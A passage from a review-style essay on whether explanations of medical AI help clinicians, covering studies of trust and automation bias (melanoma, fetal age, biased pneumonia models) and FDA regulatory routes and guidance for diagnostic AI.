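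*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known pneumonia study that illustrates what Rudin wants to preserve. Researchers had trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The researchers suspected that their more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it.

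London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that even a simple model would have learned the danger of asthma if the data had included each patient's treatment. That is right, but somebody first has to notice that the treatment data are missing. Testing the model at other hospitals would not have helped, because they also sent asthma patients to intensive care. A randomised trial might have revealed the problem, but only by harming patients, whereas reading the model's rule revealed it safely.

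Rudin's argument also applies to the hypotension index, since a plain pressure alarm predicts hypotension about as well and every anaesthetist understands it. But an interpretable model would probably not have changed the result for kidneys, because knowing how a model computes a prediction does not show whether treating the predicted event helps. The ECG trials cannot test Rudin's claim about accuracy, because they compared black boxes with usual care, not with interpretable models.

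Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to explanations of individual predictions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map on a chest X-ray marks a region but does not show which property of that region affected the prediction. Doctors usually assume it was the property they would have relied on, and so gain confidence that the map does not justify. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and regard explanations as useful mainly to developers looking for faults. Chapagai and colleagues' finding that heat maps look much the same for true and false positives supports this position, as does the pneumonia study, in which the developers found the fault.

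In the hypotension trial, the monitor in the index group also displayed measurements such as the resistance of the blood vessels, to help the anaesthetist identify why the pressure was about to fall. These measurements did not explain how the index reached its value. They did give the anaesthetist a possible physiological explanation for each alert, but patients in that group did no better.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and others have proposed adding explicability to the traditional principles of medical ethics, partly because patients can't consent to what nobody can explain to them. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors already obtain valid consent to treat idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, by describing the risks and benefits. They add that a doctor who has other information can justify a decision without the model's reasons, and one who has no other information could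 not judge those reasons anyway. The last claim goes too far, because the pneumonia researchers had no independent way to predict who would die but knew enough about asthma to see that the rule was dangerous.

### New patients and new devices

A trial is evidence that a score works with the patients, equipment and staff in that trial. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that medical AI differs from drugs in this respect, because a tablet is the same in every hospital but a model's input varies. Poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed eye specialists during its development. Blackman and Veerapen respond that such failures reflect the training data, and that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in those data without an explanation of the model's output. That comparison works for age or ethnicity, which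 developers can report, but a doctor would have to know that lighting mattered before checking it.

ECG models show a similar loss of performance. In *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies and found high performance on public benchmark datasets but more moderate results in large clinical groups and at outside hospitals. The two weak-pumping trials had consistent relative effects in American clinics and Taiwanese wards, but they used different models, each developed by researchers connected with the hospitals that tested it. The trials are good evidence for ECG screening as a strategy, but little evidence on whether either model would work in the other's hospitals.

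A hospital can test a model locally without knowing its mechanism, but this is expensive. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 62 patients whose hearts pump weakly. If 5% of its patients have the condition, it has to scan more than 1,200 people, including those the model scores as negative. Few hospitals will repeat this for every new ECG machine or software update.

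Even a partial explanation can indicate which changes call for a new test. Many bedside monitors filter out slow variations in voltage to keep the tracing steady, which can distort the ST segment and the T wave but hardly affects the width of the QRS complex. A hospital planning to use a potassium score on such monitors would have good reason to retest it, because the score depends on the T wave. Retesting would be less important for a score that relied on QRS width.

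Before using the score on a new group of patients, a hospital needs to know which changes in the body it tracks, as well as which features of the tracing it uses. Some cancer drugs weaken the heart muscle without necessarily slowing the electrical impulse. If a score for weak pumping mainly tracks slow conduction, it may miss these patients, so a cancer clinic should test it on them before treating a low score as reassuring. The score is more likely to work there if it responds to changes in the muscle itself. An overall AUROC from a general hospital doesn't show which is the case, because cancer patients would make up only a small share of the people tested.

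## Do explanations help clinicians trust medical AI when they should?

Clinicians can ignore a correct AI result or act on a wrong one, and developers often add explanations in the hope of preventing both mistakes. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute-care staff, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. In experiments, explanations often change how clinicians feel about an AI's advice, but there is much less evidence that they help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

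### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each participant judged 65 images in three rounds, at least 24 hours apart. Participants worked alone in the first round, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation marked parts of the image that resembled parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

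The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire, in which participants rated statements such as "I trust the algorithm" from 1 to 5. They measured reliance with the weight of advice:

WoA = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26, and changes hers to 27. The weight of advice is 0.75, because she moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate. It would have been 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the model's.

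Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires knowing the true answer. Nicolson and colleagues count the model as worth following when its estimate is closer to the truth than the participant's unaided estimate. If the fetus is 27 weeks old, the sonographer was right to move towards the model's estimate. If it is 31 weeks old, her first estimate was better, and the same move counts as over-reliance. Under-reliance means not moving towards the model's estimate when it is the better one.

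This definition avoids an arbitrary cutoff for a "correct" estimate, but sonographers can sometimes meet it by chance. A sonographer who ignored the model and gave a slightly different answer on the second day would move closer to the model's estimate about half the time. The study's rates of appropriate reliance, 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, should therefore be compared with a baseline of at least 50%.

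For yes-or-no diagnoses, researchers can measure separately how often clinicians follow correct advice and wrong advice. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these rates. In an invented example, a clinician and an AI assess 100 moles for melanoma. Without explanations, the clinician follows 80% of the AI's correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, these figures rise to 90% and 75%.

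| | AI right in 80 of 100 cases | AI right in 60 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without explanations | 74 | 68 |
| Correct diagnoses with explanations | 77 | 64 |
| AI errors caught without explanations | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| AI errors caught with explanations | 5 of 20 | 10 of 40 |

A study in the first setting would find that explanations improve accuracy, even though the clinician catches half as many of the model's errors with them as without them. In a hospital where the model works less well, the same explanations would do harm.

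### What explanations add to the AI's answer

In Nicolson and colleagues' study, seeing the model's estimate reduced participants' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. With explanations, the error fell to 14.3 days and the average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but both changes were within the range of chance. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their trust in the model did not increase, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 (p = 0.084). With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it.

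Individual results differed widely from the averages. One participant's estimates agreed with the model's 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and this participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose errors fell, but they gave that opinion only after the third round. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

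These explanations were unfamiliar to the participants, who normally estimate age by measuring the head. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed explanations around what dermatologists already look for. Their AI, a kind of concept bottleneck, searches a magnified image of a mole for recognised signs, such as thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the signs and outlines them on the image.

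In the study, 116 clinicians first diagnosed images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% and then to 73.2%, but the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's by about 18%. They also raised agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5%, and agreement with its wrong diagnoses from 63.0% to 67.9%. The confidence interval for the latter increase is −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points, so explanations may have made the AI's errors harder to catch, but the study doesn't establish this.

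Clinicians also trusted the AI's confident and uncertain predictions about equally, giving them average trust scores of 6.95 and 6.96, even though the explanation phase displayed how certain the AI was. If the AI tended to be more accurate when it was more certain, clinicians should have trusted the uncertain predictions less.

The best evidence that explanations can improve diagnosis is a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when an explanation accompanied it (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanations second, so some of the gain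 may come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues doubt this, citing evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly, but practice with the task could also have improved the dermatologists' accuracy.

They suggest that the follow-up succeeded where the first study did not partly because it showed only the explanation the AI was most confident in. But the AI was also more accurate and the participants had fewer tasks, so the two studies cannot show which change mattered.

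Heat maps have added little in comparable tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a gradient-based heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

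It is also unclear who benefits most. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with the most experience of examining magnified moles gained most from the explanations. The follow-up found no link between this benefit and years in dermatology. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which the least experienced clinicians gained most and experts did not gain significantly.

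### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, built some AI models to be wrong, because a model that is usually right gives clinicians few errors to catch. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

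Each participant assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw heat maps. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's own account by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them had a reason to reject the prediction.

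The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference of 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even at the upper end of that interval, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Alone | With AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
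| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Balanced accuracy, melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Balanced accuracy, melanoma | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 457 hospital clinicians | Accuracy, respiratory failure | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Same clinicians | Accuracy, respiratory failure | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
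| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Error in fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each was on a standard scale. The researchers showed them a suggested rating for each mammogram and said it came from an AI, but they had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

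Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection. Three in ten of the suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a marketed product would produce. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far radiologists will follow wrong advice than of how often they do so at work.

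Doctors who agree with wrong AI advice are not always showing automation bias, because a difficult case can mislead the doctor and the AI in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* controlled for this by also running the AI in the background of consultations where physicians did not see its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time (29 of 51), compared with 40.4% (19 of 47) for physicians who did not see it. The difference of about 16 points could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the 56.9% that a study without a control would have reported as over-reliance.

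How much clinicians say they trust an AI does not reliably predict what they will do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mainly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever their attitude to AI. They also judged the drug more effective in those patients, so following the advice had affected the evidence they might have used to notice the error.

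Clinicians do not always over-rely on AI. The nurse study cites, as a contrast to its own result, work by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice, but relied little on the AI overall. Clinicians with expertise in the task may lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Once they had explanations, participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study also showed more than twice as much under-reliance as over-reliance.

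### Why a plausible explanation can make matters worse

An explanation helps a clinician detect an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and its explanations look sensible in 90% of those cases. If its explanations also look sensible in 90% of the cases it gets wrong, then the AI is right in 80% of the cases with sensible explanations, the same as its overall accuracy.

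| Share of wrong results with a sensible-looking explanation | Chance the AI is right if the explanation looks sensible | Chance the AI is right if it looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 85% | 81% | 73% |

In the first row, the clinician should usually reject a result with an odd explanation. In the second, a sensible explanation raises the chance that the AI is right by only one percentage point, so it gives the clinician almost no reason to be more confident. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray maps seem to belong in the second row because they looked much alike for true and false positives.

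Ghassemi and colleagues object that heat maps don't give the AI's reason, so doctors supply one themselves. This applies to skin images too. Chanda and colleagues (2024) point out that the highlighted part of a mole may contain both a sign of melanoma and a surgical skin mark, in which case the dermatologist cannot tell which one the AI used.

Lists of influential inputs, such as SHAP plots, carry the same risk. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart patients strongly supported SHAP plots, and many said the plots fitted their clinical experience. One expected NT-proBNP, a natriuretic peptide, to matter most, and commented, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." But atrial fibrillation also raises NT-proBNP, so a false alarm caused by that condition would put NT-proBNP at the top of the plot too. The match shows that the model uses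 a sensible input in general, but not that its result is right for this patient.

For a multimodal score, a display can also show what each kind of data suggests on its own. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this outside medicine with 240 people judging the prices of used cars. An AI combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose cases so that its combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

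Participants who could see both assessments followed the advice more when the two agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had deliberately designed the study so that agreement didn't predict accuracy. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change participants' decisions. In a real medical device, agreement may well predict accuracy, which would justify some extra reliance. But it can still mislead, because atrial fibrillation may make both an ECG and a blood test point to weak pumping.

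*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. It adds that lay people showed more automation bias than experienced physicians, who were better at resisting wrong advice. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and people without clinical training viewed skin images. According to the article, explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

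### Do physiological explanations work better?

The available comparisons test explanations in clinical language, not physiological explanations. The melanoma AI's explanations list signs that a dermatologist can see, but not the process that produces them. In the closest test, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted an AI's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP plot or no explanation. This is good evidence that clinicians prefer their own terms, but acceptance would also rise if clinicians became more willing to follow wrong advice.

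No published experiment seems to have given cardiologists a physiological explanation, a heat map or a feature list for a heart tracing and then measured how often they followed wrong results. The subtitle of *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) refers to a "missing link" between the explainability of ECG models and clinical trust. The maps that attribution methods produce are also an unreliable basis for trust. *Signal or noise?* tested 12 of these methods on 873,710 averaged heartbeats and found that they were unstable across versions of a model and depended only partly on what the model had learned.

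A physiological explanation might have a practical advantage because the clinician can check it. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they were given an explanation. If a potassium score comes with the statement that the T waves are tall and narrow, as they are when potassium is high, a doctor can look at the T waves and order a blood test. Nobody can check a SHAP value of 0.12 against the patient in this way. But a false physiological explanation may persuade doctors more than a heat map would, because it resembles what they learned in medical school.

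A direct test would include wrong results as well as right ones, and a control for the mere presence of an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable control. The researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled which patient features were paired with which contributions, and did not tell the physicians that the explanations were faulty. If doctors were as willing to follow an ECG score with a shuffled explanation as with the original, they would not be using the explanation's content.

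### What clinicians and regulators ask for

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops where the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) brought together health professionals, regulators and data scientists to discuss explanations of medical AI. Participants examined three models that predicted heart attacks from 22 variables in 10,000 synthetic patient records, along with several kinds of explanation for them.

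Regulators favoured global explanations, which cover many patients. Clinicians wanted to know whether a result fitted clinical knowledge and the patient in front of them. The difference makes sense, since regulators have to judge how a device will behave for everyone it is used on, while clinicians have to decide how to treat one person. The group also considered a pilot study in which local explanations, which cover a single patient's result, raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall. But clinicians also relied on the AI too much, which the group regarded as a safety concern with legal implications.

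*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues that also supports local explanations. Radiologists who saw the relevant features of the individual X-ray were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, than those who saw a typical example of the diagnosis. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them. The two formats differed both in scope and in what they displayed, so the result does not show whether local explanations are better in general.

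The cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted SHAP plots to include normal ranges for each measurement, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Even the MHRA's experts received a short tutorial before they assessed the models. One participant in Nicolson and colleagues' study wanted no explanation, and wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be enough for them to use it confidently.

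### Displays and training that reduce over-reliance

The best-supported remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that users must think before they accept the advice. For example, a system can require a doctor to enter a diagnosis before it shows its own. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites an experiment in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface included such a step. Mishra and colleagues note that this benefit requires more effort from users. That is a serious drawback in a busy ward, and doctors may start entering a token diagnosis just to see the AI's answer.

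Warnings also seem to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI. Warnings about AI error reduced how much they adopted its bias. The diseases, images and AI were fictitious to exclude the effects of prior knowledge. Participants therefore had no expertise to draw on, so the effect on specialists could be smaller or larger.

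Showing clinicians less may be better. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments of a multimodal AI only when they conflict, with a statement of what the conflict means for reliability. This would remove the reassuring effect of visible agreement. They base the proposal on their results but have not yet tested it.

The setting matters as well as the display. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of these, clinicians still relied on the AI somewhat too much, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the most useful kind of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel.

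A hospital could apply that advice by including known errors in its training sessions and counting how many the staff catch. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and an earlier error might have made them more careful. The training would have to be repeated, because most of these experiments lasted only a few sessions, and a clinician who uses a good score for a year may see very few errors that anyone identifies.

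## What does the US regulator ask about how a diagnostic AI works?

To sell a diagnostic AI in the United States, a manufacturer must show the FDA that the device is safe and effective enough for its intended use, or equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA asks how the manufacturer built the model, which data it used, and how well the model performs in different groups of patients. It does not require the manufacturer to know which process in the body the score tracks. Explanation matters more for software that only advises doctors and for biomarkers in drug trials.

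### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), AI devices have mostly been Class II, and most reached the market through the 510(k) route. On this route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.

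A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and sets special controls, such as specific tests or label warnings, which later devices of that type must also meet. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence.

A manufacturer can complete any of these routes without identifying a mechanism, and the predicate doesn't have to contain AI. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can count as equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other conditions, it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The comparison works well for a network that measures ejection fraction from an ultrasound scan, because a doctor can measure the same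 quantity by hand. The comparison is less informative for a score that has no counterpart in ordinary medicine. After the FDA grants a De Novo request for such a score, a competitor can cite that score as a predicate. The competitor's score may rely on quite different features of the tracing, as long as it has the same use, meets the special controls and performs comparably.

Software also changes after sale. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their submissions, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission. This is practical for models that need retraining, but if the plan covers only overall accuracy, the manufacturer could miss a change in what the score tracks. For example, a retrained score for weak pumping might keep the same AUROC while relying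 more on slow conduction, and so become worse at detecting heart damage from cancer drugs.

### A link to the condition without a mechanism

The FDA uses a three-part scheme for the clinical evidence behind medical software. The scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, which published it in 2017 in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still refers manufacturers to that document. An ECG score for weak pumping would have to meet the three requirements roughly as follows.

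| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The score relates to weak pumping | Published research, guidelines, or a new comparison of scores with ultrasound results |
| Analytical validation | The software computes the score correctly and reliably from the tracing | Software tests, repeated recordings of the same patients |
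| Clinical validation | The score identifies weak pumping in the intended patients and setting | Sensitivity and specificity in the kinds of clinic that will use it |

Valid clinical association comes closest to a requirement for physiological explanation, but it only concerns whether the output and the condition are associated. For troponin, the association rests on decades of research into how injured heart muscle releases the protein, most of it independent of any one manufacturer's test. A newly trained score has no such history. Its developer will often establish the association by comparing scores with ultrasound results and then use a similar comparison for clinical validation, so the association requirement adds little beyond a good AUROC.

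An association can also be valid without being specific. A manufacturer could truthfully show that an ECG score is associated with weak pumping of the heart even if the score mainly measures heart disease in general, as the scores tested on 233,689 people seemed to do. The Hypotension Prediction Index has a valid association with hypotension because it closely follows current blood pressure.

Some associations would probably strike any reviewer as absurd. Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans, and it did so with moderate accuracy (cited in Fraser, 2026, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*). The forum defines a valid association as one that is clinically accepted or well founded, so a reviewer could reject such a score as implausible. But a manufacturer can meet the definition with a body of evidence alone, and most shortcuts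 are harder to spot.

### What the 2025 draft guidance asks for

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is its most detailed account of what it wants to know about a model. Even final guidance only makes recommendations, which manufacturers may meet in other ways, and a draft has less authority. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists finalising the draft as only a second-tier goal. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, and it was still a draft in October 2026.

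In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that AI devices can be hard to understand because many models are opaque and rely on "data correlations that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". It asks manufacturers to be transparent and to control bias, meaning systematic errors that may affect some patients more than others, but it does not ask them to find a biological mechanism that explains the correlations.

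The FDA uses "mechanism" in another sense, since it regards the model as part of the device's mechanism of action. It therefore expects manufacturers to describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The description covers the inputs, the architecture, the features, the training method, the thresholds and any pretrained model, including the data it was trained on. An engineer could rebuild a score for weak heart pumping from this description without learning whether the score tracks slow conduction or weak muscle.

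Users get a simpler account. The FDA defines transparency as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design in a form that people can understand and act on. The label should state that the device uses AI, what the output means, which patients supplied the data, how performance varies between groups, and any known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of the disease. The FDA adds that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

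Manufacturers do not have to provide heat maps or lists of influential inputs. If they do, the FDA wants them to test these displays on the intended users, because a poorly designed explanation can significantly mislead people. This is sensible given the experiments on clinicians. The draft also describes usability tests that check whether users correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply information from the device. A dermatologist might understand a highlighted image and still accept a wrong diagnosis, so to measure whether users rely on the AI appropriately, a manufacturer would have to include cases in which it is wrong.

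The FDA also writes that appropriate transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device. Greater willingness may help manufacturers, but it is a poor measure of whether people use the device well.

### Testing for shortcuts

Much of the draft concerns shortcuts, which the FDA usually calls confounders or spurious correlations. Its examples include melanoma photographs that contain a ruler, and datasets in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients. A model that relies on a shortcut will appear accurate if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. The FDA therefore recommends test data from sites that supplied no training data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for results by patient group, site and equipment, which would reveal whether a model relies on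 recognising a hospital's scanner.

Outside testing did not reveal the problem with the hypotension index, but another FDA recommendation might have helped to. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare a diagnostic AI with a clinician, a validated device or standard care on the same patients. For the index, a fair comparator would have been the blood pressure already shown on the monitor. But a manufacturer that can choose its comparator might choose a weaker one.

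In the draft, the FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality inputs before making a diagnosis. It describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One rejects more photographs and so appears more accurate, although some of the rejected photographs may simply show difficult cases. Suppose 100 people have the disease, and the model detects it in 76 of the 80 with clear photographs and 8 of the 20 with poor ones.

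| | App accepts every photograph | App rejects the 20 poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity among accepted photographs | 84% | 95% |
| Sensitivity if every rejected case counts as missed | 84% | 76% |

The stricter app looks better because it gives no answer in the cases that are hardest for the model. Hatib and colleagues' sampling rule for the hypotension index had a similar effect. To prevent this, the FDA recommends reporting how many inputs the software rejects and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of them wrong.

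### How much evidence stands behind authorised devices

In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service estimated that about 1,450 AI devices had been authorised since the first in 1995. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. There is less public evidence for them than you would expect from the draft guidance.

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 of these devices. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%) and stated that 218 (24.1%) had none. For the remaining fifth, the documents were unclear. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning that researchers analysed existing data, 41 were prospective and 12 (about 1.3% of all 903 devices) were randomised.

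The other devices may still be accurate, since public summaries leave out much of what a manufacturer submits, and a 510(k) device can sometimes show equivalence with laboratory tests. Missing performance data matter more for an unexplained score, because those data are the main reason to believe it. The gaps are largest in subgroup results, where shortcuts are most likely to show up. Only 28.7% of the studies reported results by sex, and 23.2% by age group.

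Published trials have a similar weakness. Fraser reports that only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning gave details of performance errors. Such details can reveal what a model relies on, for example if most of its false positives come from patients with one heart rhythm. Fraser takes a position close to the FDA's, arguing that developers should report validation and performance in enough detail to make a model's output explainable, but need not explain its internal operations.

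### Software that only advises doctors

Congress gave explanation a formal role in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. The FDA reissued the new guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

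Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a recording system such as an ECG machine. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

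For a program to meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its label identify the inputs and explain why they matter, summarise the method in plain language, describe the data behind the algorithm, and report the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. One FDA example is a program that uses the radiologist's report and the medical record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition partly because the doctor cannot see which key variables influenced its suggestions.

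A list of influential inputs could probably fill that gap, but these recommendations do not require a physiological explanation. A manufacturer could describe an AI technique, its data and its validation without knowing why the inputs predict the disease. The legal condition also concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, which is easier to establish than what they actually do with it. The FDA recognises this difference to some extent. It discusses automation bias at length, says some developers may need usability testing, and excludes software for urgent decisions because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

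A better explanation does not make a biomarker that comes from a signal eligible for the exemption. The FDA counts both the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns, so a score for weak pumping calculated from the tracing is a device, even if its manufacturer can explain every causal step from heart muscle to score.

| Software | Does the FDA enforce device rules? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
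| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a natriuretic peptide | No | Supports a doctor's judgement with familiar information |
| Same, plus genetic variants without established relevance | Yes | Relevance of an input is not established |
| Same as the first, but for the next 24 hours | Yes | Decision is urgent |
| Suggests follow-up for a lung patient from age and average daily steps | No | Doctor can review the inputs and the method |
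| Finds a possible irregular rhythm in five successive intervals between heartbeats | Yes | Analyses a pattern |
| Estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin readings over 24 hours | Yes | Analyses a pattern |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from patient records | Yes | Directs an urgent decision |

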